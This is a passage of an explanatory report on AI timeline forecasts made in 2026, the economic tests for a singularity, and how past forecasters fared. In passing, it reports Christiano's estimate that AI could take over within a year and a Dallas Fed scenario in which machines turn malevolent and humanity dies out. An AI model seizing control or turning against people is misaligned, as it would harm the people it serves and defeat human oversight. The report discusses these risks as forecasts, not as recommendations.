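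Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April shift mostly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, based on his favourable impression of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, which he had used. At his new doubling time, the second change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

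In August the group revised its model to forecast slower takeoffs. The model had treated better algorithms as improving AI immediately, but a company first has to train a new AI system with them. Lifland also set his own dates later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same in 2025, when the earlier model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028 and he forecast 2030.

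The forecasters' own ranges remained very wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

The August update also clarified that all the group's dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A government ban or a long voluntary pause would therefore not prove the forecasts wrong. This assumption makes them more precise about technology but harder to check for accuracy.

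### The November update

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues released a new forecast with a title to the effect that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 after all. They expected a SAR in 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, both assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone, had been January 2030, so his timeline had shortened by at least two years in under three months.

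Their starting point was the estimate that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. A simple calculation gives the same answer. METR's main analysis found a rate of 1.9x, or 0.9 above normal, and METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the excess:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of AI causing an acceleration of at least 1.7x by November was less than 4%. Cotra calculates that a 1.7x acceleration requires a labour uplift of at least 4x. In August, Kokotajlo had put the uplift for coding alone at 2x.

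According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the forecasters compared this with their story by using the model to reproduce the rough trend of *AI 2027*. That trend reached 1.7x in about April 2027, so reality seemed to be five months ahead. Reality had been behind the story on most other measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated progress at roughly 65% of the story's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. In August, AI's contribution to research was one of the measures furthest behind. If it was ahead three months later, either AI became much more useful very quickly or the estimates are too noisy to support a comparison in months.

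When a model gives a result less than a 4% chance and it occurs anyway, the model may be wrong, something unlikely may have happened, or the measurement may be off. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if the true acceleration were at least 1.7x, and 15% of the time if it were lower. Someone who fully trusted the August model should then give only an 18% chance that the true acceleration is 1.7x or more. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model was wrong. They had good reason not to trust it fully, but they could not confidently say which part had failed.

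They then estimated a date for a SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for a SAR | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Assumes no further speed-up from automation |
| Extend Anthropic staff's reports of their own labour uplift | Mid-2028 | People may overestimate their uplift |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 | Assumes no further speed-up from automation |
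| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 | The date depends on whether the staff reports are right |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought | Some time in 2027 | Assumes a software-only singularity |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match 1.7x | February 2027 | Treats 1.7x as correct |

The earliest and latest dates these methods give are more than a year apart. Most of the straight-line methods leave out the feedback loop, so their dates could be too late. Relying on the staff reports could make a date too early.

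February 2027 is the least convincing date, though it comes from the most elaborate method. The forecasters kept only simulations that were very unlikely under the model. In a typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That fits poorly with METR's view that AI could still do little on its own, although Halstead had cited some contrary evidence, preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert researchers' taste on tasks with checkable answers. When the forecasters also required an acceleration of 1.2x in May, the dates moved later, because most of the simulations they had kept were speeding up faster than that.

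### Forecasters who looked at the same autumn

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and later headed safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He put the risk of AI taking over within that year closer to 10% than to 1%.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a widely followed podcast, wrote that earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 plausible. One reader, who used AI at work every day, objected that he saw no sign of this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agreed that today's models are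 worse workers because they lack basic learning abilities, a point he had been making for a year and a half.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the probability of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and thought that many were only catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

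Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was much more doubtful. In a discussion with Kokotajlo (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he gave a software-only singularity a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
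| Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Erdil | Software-only singularity | 10% to 20% within three years |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

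Several of these forecasts are closer than they look. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project are on opposite sides of 50% but may differ by only ten or twenty percentage points. Christiano's one-in-three estimate is near the bottom of the group's range for TED-AI, and his deadline is a few weeks earlier.

Erdil traced his more fundamental disagreement to how much each person believes in the software loop, and he thinks the evidence is too limited for high confidence. He and other researchers derived an r of 0.83 from computer chess, a value at which the loop slows down. Kokotajlo thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. After that, he expected progress to accelerate and weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly.

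The two also made predictions for 2027 that people can soon check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at about human speed.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the effects to take longer still. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. Since their argument is mostly about what happens outside AI companies, it could be right even if a SAR arrived in 2027, unless the SAR's successors found ways round the delays.

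### Growth that reaches infinity

The best-known technical criticism of *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, concerned the model used to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. That model gave a lot of weight to *superexponential* growth in time horizons, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, like the series in Solomonoff's argument. The table shows how long AI would take to reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year, from different starting points.

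| Starting time horizon | Steady five-month doublings | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 55 months | 34 months |
| One minute | 84 months | 42 months |
| One second | 114 months | 45 months |

Starting at one second instead of one hour delays the result by almost five years if the doublings are steady, but by only 11 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The assumed shape of the curve nearly determines the answer, and data about what AI can do today hardly affect it. Changing the 10% can move the date by years, and a few years of measurements can't establish whether the right figure is 10%, 5% or zero.

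One reason to expect a curve like this is that an AI that could do everything people do would have no maximum task length, so steady doubling must eventually understate its progress. But this doesn't show when the curve starts to bend.

One author accepted some of titotal's criticisms and promised changes to the write-up, but still disagreed about method. The new model was the larger response. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were writing that people disagreed strongly about superexponential growth in time horizons, and that this led to vastly different predictions. That was one reason they turned to coding uplift. They expect its growth to be somewhat superexponential too, but forecasts based on it depend much less on that assumption. The calculations with Kokotajlo's inputs show a different weakness in the uplift method, which is that its dates depend on present-day uplift, and estimates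 of that range from 1.04x to 4x.

Critics had mostly argued that the group's models were too fast, but if METR is right, the August model was too slow. That weakens the case for correcting such forecasts by simply adding a few years, as Lifland had done. It doesn't vindicate the superexponential curve, because a model with inputs this uncertain can be wrong in either direction.

### How many independent opinions are there?

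Several informed people shortened their forecasts within two weeks, but they relied partly on the same evidence and on one another, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Lifland and colleagues named METR's assessment as the most important single influence on their update. Patel's essay cites it as the first example of AI speeding up AI research. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the essay. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that Christiano's interview had added to his reasons for expecting drastic change within months.

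The AI Futures Project's three sets of estimates are also not fully independent. Kokotajlo chose a five-month doubling time for coding uplift, longer than the surveys suggested, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Deferring to well-informed colleagues probably improves each person's forecast, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence.

Outsiders also can't fully check the shared source, because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence. 凤凰网 reports that, according to the forecasters, a published chart supports the 1.9x, but there is much less public evidence for the 80% share and the resulting 1.7x. Most of the November extrapolations also use figures from Anthropic. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) noted Anthropic's financial interest in appearing to accelerate but still concluded that a crude form of self-improvement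 had begun.

Revising one number could therefore change several forecasts at once. METR said an overall rate of 1.3x would not surprise it. If the rate were 1.3x and AI still caused 80% of the excess, the AI-caused acceleration would be about 1.24x. That is almost the same as the 1.2x the forecasters had assumed for May, so the sudden jump that persuaded them would nearly disappear.

Shared surroundings may matter as much as shared data. In *Where I stand on RSI*, written before METR's report, Lambert (2026) argued that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies any worry about AI. He wrote that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had already been anxious a year earlier, and that working alongside thousands of AI agents could only make them more anxious.

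Still, the forecasts are partly independent. Mowshowitz thought that the companies' own statements had justified much of the shift months before METR reported. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, so he may have seen evidence from a second company, although he gave the interview as a private citizen. Comparable measurements from OpenAI or Google would test the 2027 forecasts better than more opinions based on the assessment of Anthropic.

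## Economists, growth figures and financial markets

Most forecasts for 2027 rely on evidence from one AI company. Economic statistics and bond prices offer a partly independent check on them. Up to mid-2026, they showed growing investment in computers and software but no departure from trend in the growth of output or productivity. The typical economist expects growth to stay below 4% a year even if AI outperforms people at most tasks.

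### Faster growth and explosive growth

US output per person has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870, which doubles it every 37 years. Economists use "singularity" to mean growth at least ten times as fast. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) sets the threshold at economic growth of 20% a year, which doubles output in under four years. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses 30%, which doubles it in about two years and eight months.

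A technology can make people much richer without causing a singularity. Suppose AI makes every worker 10% more productive, and companies take ten years to adopt it. Annual growth rises by about one percentage point for that decade and then returns to its old rate. Incomes stay 10% higher than they would have been without AI.

In explosive growth, the growth rate keeps rising. A shortage of people normally prevents this, because a country that builds a second factory also has to staff it. If machines could do all the work, including making more machines, doubling the machines would double output, and some of the extra output would be used to build more machines. That alone would give fast but steady growth. If the machines also kept improving, growth would speed up, much as in Good's loop but across a whole economy.

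In June 2025, Wynne and Derr, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, published *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. It includes a chart of US output per person since 1870, extended to 2050 under several AI scenarios. In one, a "benign" singularity, machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends. In another, machines turn malevolent and humanity dies out.

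Both lines on the chart are hypothetical, and Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for giving either much weight. They thought it more reasonable to expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, the bottom of Goldman Sachs's range, which goes up to 3 points. That would leave incomes about 3% higher, or a few thousand dollars per person in 2050. Wynne and Derr, both Fed economists, thought the idea worth charting, but the views are their own and not the bank's.

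### The work that AI can't do

Whether growth could explode depends heavily on the tasks that remain hard to automate. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published the best-known analysis of this question in 2018. According to a summary by Chow and colleagues, automation could in theory lead to infinite output in finite time, but these hard-to-automate tasks could prevent it.

Suppose a product takes ten hours of work, and AI learns to do nine of them a thousand times faster. The product now takes one hour and about half a minute. The same workforce can make almost ten times as many, provided everyone moves to the work AI can't do. Making the AI a million times faster would then raise output by less than 1%. After that, output can grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining hour of work.

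This is a strong argument against growth that accelerates for ever, but a much weaker one against a decade of very fast growth. Tenfold growth over ten years is about 26% a year, which is above Nordhaus's threshold. The limit also disappears if AI becomes able to do the last hour. In Nordhaus's example, cutting an aircraft crew from two pilots to one doubles labour productivity, but cutting it from one to none makes productivity infinite.

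Consumer spending can create a bottleneck too. When something gets much cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on things that are still expensive, so the slow-growing parts of the economy come to dominate. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s. Nordhaus looked for it in 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929 and found that the categories whose prices fell fastest had lost a slight share of spending. This slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

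### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, also worked out what the statistics should show if a singularity were approaching. His model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, chiefly labour. If it is above 1, computers and software account for a growing share of production, and growth accelerates. In one simulation, with a constant number of workers, information technology improving by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years.

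Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. His singularity therefore doesn't need AI that improves itself. His tests are designed to detect the effects of an intelligence explosion on the rest of the economy, not its start inside a company.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found in US data up to about 2015 | Result |
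|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Elasticity close to 1, too uncertain to say which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital receives a growing share of income | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
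| Information technology makes up a growing share of capital | Rising, especially intellectual property | Weakly positive |
| Official figures miss a productivity boom | No broad acceleration in industries that use the technology | Negative |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends and concluded that a singularity was roughly a century or more away. Simple extrapolation is a poor way to date a process that is supposed to accelerate. But productivity growth, the most direct test, was slowing, when an approaching singularity should make it speed up.

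Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates this work every month. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests and added measures such as interest rates and electricity generation, for 12 indicators in all. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because a singularity might lower it if each machine produced ever more.

On 1 July 2026 the lab rated six indicators as neutral, including growth in output, output per hour and total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain). It rated four as mild evidence of a transformation: real interest rates, electricity generation, and two measures of investment in computing equipment and software. It rated two as strong evidence: capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business assets. Overall, the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

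The lab calls an indicator "strong" if it reaches the top 5% of a range simulated from data before 2020, with any trend held flat from 2010. The label is generous because an indicator can qualify by continuing an existing trend, and the lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical rise. By chance alone, about 0.6 of the 12 indicators would be rated strong and 1.8 mild. The actual counts of two and four are higher, but several of the indicators measure overlapping things.

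### What 69 economists forecast

The most detailed evidence on what economists expect comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). From October 2025 to February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this.

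Participants considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, similar to those in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. On average, economists gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, compared with 47% for the moderate scenario and 39% for the slow one.

Taking all the scenarios together, the median in every group was for the US economy to grow by 2.4% or 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029. Most official and private forecasts were around 2%. Assuming rapid progress raised the economists' median to only 3.3%. Their forecasts for the late 2040s were not much higher:

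| Group | Yearly growth from 2045 to 2049 if AI progress is rapid | Median 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |

Growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the economy 25% larger by 2050, but the United States has grown that fast before. Economists also expected that if AI progresses rapidly, the share of adults in the labour force would fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing roughly half the fall. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected higher growth in rich countries, at 5% in 2050 if progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%.

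*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives the economists' reasons. Many noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the years needed to build power stations and data centres. Some pointed out that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth.

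These delays explain the forecast for 2029 much better than the one for 2049. By 2049, AI and robots that could do most work as cheaply as people would have existed for nearly twenty years. An economist who expects 3.5% growth then has to believe that some bottleneck will last, that governments will hold the technology back, or that the machines will be less useful than the scenario implies.

Other economists get very different results when they model advanced AI. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic's institute, modelled an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, raising growth to 15% a year. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. They offer these as illustrations rather than forecasts, but the range shows how much the results depend on assumptions about what AI can replace.

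### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve. Karger and colleagues found the opposite. They split the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into three parts:

- About 84% was each economist's own uncertainty.
- About 16% was disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario.
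- Only 0.3% was disagreement about which scenario would happen.

Nearly all the disagreement was therefore about economics. However, when people expect AI to have small effects, the method can hardly produce any other result. Suppose two economists agree that rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, but one puts the chance of rapid progress at 5% and the other at 25%. They disagree sharply about AI, yet their overall growth forecasts differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

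The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one economist may picture AI that barely qualifies while another pictures superintelligence. The calculation would count the resulting gap in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have interpreted the scenarios differently, but think this had a limited effect because the written explanations suggest a broadly shared understanding.

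### The interest-rate test

Surveys record what people say. Chow and colleagues proposed looking at what investors do, using real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save, and people who expect to be dead have none. Either belief should make borrowers compete for scarcer savings and push rates up. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

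real interest rate ≈ impatience + expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

With 1% for impatience and 2% for growth, the rate is 3%. Suppose growth might jump to 30% a year in five years. The table shows what the same reasoning implies for a ten-year bond.

| What investors believe | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Growth stays at 2% | 3% |
| 20% chance that growth jumps to 30% after five years | About 4.5% |
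| 20% chance of extinction within ten years | About 5.2% |
| Growth is certain to jump to 30% after five years | About 15% |

Near-certainty about a singularity would have an unmistakable effect on real interest rates, while a one-in-five chance would raise them by only a percentage point or two, which other forces can easily do. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers over how AI might affect the natural rate, the level at which real interest rates tend to settle. One policymaker had argued that tariffs and other fiscal policy were pushing it strongly down.

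Stock prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would reduce the present value of those profits, and extinction would make them worthless. An AI stock boom may therefore show only that investors expect certain companies to do well.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a post on an online forum. They noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In a later paper, they found that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Data from 89 countries gave similar results. But none of this evidence comes from growth anywhere near 30%, so applying it to a singularity is a long extrapolation.

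The theory also depends on what kind of growth people expect. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly makes existing goods cheaper, an extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich. If it brings new goods, such as a treatment for ageing, a dollar might be worth more after the change than before, so people would save.

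### How bonds react to new models

Long-term bond yields have fallen around major AI releases, whereas the simple theory predicts a rise. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led Metaculus forecasters to expect AGI sooner.

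If the simple theory is right, the average release made investors expect slightly slower growth, or a slightly lower chance of either extinction or unlimited abundance. That would be an odd response to impressive models. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations, one of which is that AI may enrich wealthy households, which save a lot and buy safe bonds. They say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

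*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and a co-author, offers an explanation based on public finances for why good news about AI could lower Treasury yields even while investors became more optimistic. Official rules of thumb imply that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the US government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth would do the reverse, making government debt safer.

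Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extended an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study to open models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields rose around releases of open models and fell around releases of closed ones, so AI's total effect on yields may be smaller than Andrews and Farboodi's study suggests.

These studies are good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but poor evidence of what they expect from it. They also weaken the interest-rate test for small changes in belief, because it is unclear which way yields should move. The test still works for extreme beliefs, since safer public debt might reduce the extra return investors demand for risk but could hardly cancel the 12 points that certainty about explosive growth would add in the example. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab described ten-year real rates as elevated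 but not decisively outside their historical range. Investors may see a modest chance of a singularity, or rates may be up for ordinary reasons.

### Could the effects simply be late?

People who expect an explosion soon can argue that economic statistics lag behind technology, and the latest figures are consistent with that. BMO Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, reported that US output per hour rose by 2.8% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. This was a clear improvement, but BMO thought it was a little early to see much effect from AI. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists expected labour productivity to grow by 2.5% a year by 2030 with moderate AI progress and 3.2% with rapid progress. The 2.8% figure falls between the two, but a single year's growth is too noisy to favour either scenario.

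Employment figures are no clearer. Karger and colleagues review research showing a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the US occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline among young workers, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. Something else, such as weaker demand, may explain part of the decline.

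The Stanford indicators fit a lag between investment and output fairly well, since companies have to buy and install a technology before they can produce more with it. Investment in software and computing equipment has risen and electricity generation is growing slightly faster than usual, while output and productivity are still on their earlier trends. But the figures would look the same during an investment boom that later disappointed.

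A related reply is that the boom has already begun and official statistics miss it. In a paper described in Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, economists from Anthropic, the University of Virginia and the Bank of Canada estimated that the US AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. But the sector is still less than 1% of the economy, and the adjustment counts better and cheaper AI as more output. Nordhaus's answer to this kind of argument was that if a business tool improves enormously and the statistics miss it, the businesses using it should still appear to become more productive. National figures up to July 2026 showed no such jump in productivity.

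Lags also don't explain interest rates, because investors can respond to a boom long before it arrives. Someone who expects explosive growth within ten years has to argue that markets are wrong, that investors put the odds fairly low, or that the growth will mostly bring new goods worth saving for.

The lag explanation is most convincing over short periods. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace concerned research inside one company and came four months after the July update of the Stanford indicators. A software explosion could begin there without measurably changing national output that year. The explanation becomes weaker the longer very capable AI exists without a rise in growth. By the late 2040s, a long delay would be hard to distinguish from the permanent bottlenecks that Aghion, Jones and Jones described.

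## How earlier forecasts turned out

Economists, panelists and scenario writers disagree widely about the next few years. Current data can't yet show who is right, but their past accuracy is another way to choose between them. Since 2025, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve, while the heads of AI companies have slightly overestimated it. None of them has a record of predicting the speed of a takeoff, because nobody has seen one.

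### Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates

Vinge's 1993 essay set two deadlines for a machine of greater-than-human intelligence. The first, thirty years, passed in 2023 without one. The second, the end of 2030, is four years away. In *Technological Singularity*, a version of the essay, Vinge explained that he gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right, the second deadline will be met with time to spare. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects AGI around 2050, if it comes this century, which would be too late.

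Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains many more predictions that people can already check, covering life in 2009 and 2019. An early assessment found that about half of the predictions for 2009 were right. The predictions for 2019 did much worse. When 34 volunteers graded 105 of them, they judged more than half plainly false and only about a quarter true or partly true. They all rejected his claim that phone calls would routinely project three-dimensional images into people's eyes. He did better on privacy, where he expected both strong encryption and databases that recorded almost everything people did.

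IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also tried to assess Kurzweil's record but had trouble scoring it. Some predictions came true late and for reasons he hadn't given. For example, most meetings and classes moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic.

A charitable reading is that Kurzweil is right about the direction of change but sets his dates too early. If his predictions come true ten years late, most of those for 2019 should hold by 2029. If they take twice as long as he thinks, most should hold by 2039. In 2005 he forecast the singularity for 2045, which the same corrections would move to 2055 or 2085.

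AI itself may turn out to be the exception. Kurzweil has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test (hold a conversation that people can't tell from a human one) by 2029, and several forecasters now expect far more by that date. But he based his dates on hardware. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that human-level AI would follow once ordinary computers matched the brain's capacity, whereas later analysis suggests that algorithms, data and training methods also matter. An accurate date would therefore only weakly support his method.

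### Ninety-five older predictions

Vinge and Kurzweil are famous partly because their dates still look plausible, so a larger sample is a fairer test. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates often differed by fifty years or more. Forecasters most often chose a date 15 to 25 years ahead, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found little evidence for a popular theory that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

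Their most quoted finding, that experts predict no differently from anyone else, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, worked out that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

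| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The corrected figures show real differences between groups, though the data are sparse. The tendency to say "about twenty years" largely remains, especially among people who work on AGI. Some of these predictions may still come true. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, everyone who said "twenty years" in 2010 will have been right. But an answer that people give in every decade contains almost no information about when AI will arrive.

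Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results, because experts judge best when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. People predicting when human-level AI will arrive have neither advantage, but those forecasting benchmark scores now have both, since they can check their forecasts within a year or two.

### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI and sits on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In October 2026, he judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. He thought company leaders had been a little too optimistic, and that anything they promised in six months should have been expected to take six to 18.

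| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems with checkable answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes with 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
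| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The two benchmark forecasts are Todd's, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel, so the typical panelist missed by more. The time-horizon forecasts look odd beside the panel's spring survey. Its experts and superforecasters expected a time horizon of about three and a half hours by the end of the year, but AI had reached three hours in April, the month the survey opened.

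Todd blames two errors for his misses. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he guessed that the pace would fall halfway back to the older trend, which it didn't. He also misread low scores. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 10% three years later, while doubling it each year gives 32%. Doubling is often the better guide for low scores, though it has to stop as a score nears 100%.

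This comparison has weaknesses. Todd chose the questions and graded himself, and his misses are not independent. If the faster trend after 2024 caused most of them, those misses together are little more evidence than a single miss. The panel's spring survey also showed that superforecasters are not always the slowest group.

"Almost everyone", in Todd's title, is also too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median answer to another survey was close on several benchmarks. Respondents expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual one was 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, but AI reached 72.6%. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, where they expected 88% and AI reached 81%. Their clearest error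 was underestimating the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

AI researchers also had a respectable record at first. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, they estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Seven years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their estimates and found that, taken together, they looked "just right".

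### The mathematics miss

The same series of surveys later produced one of the worst forecasts in the field. In December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, less than two years later, in September 2026.

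On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that the steps were valid.

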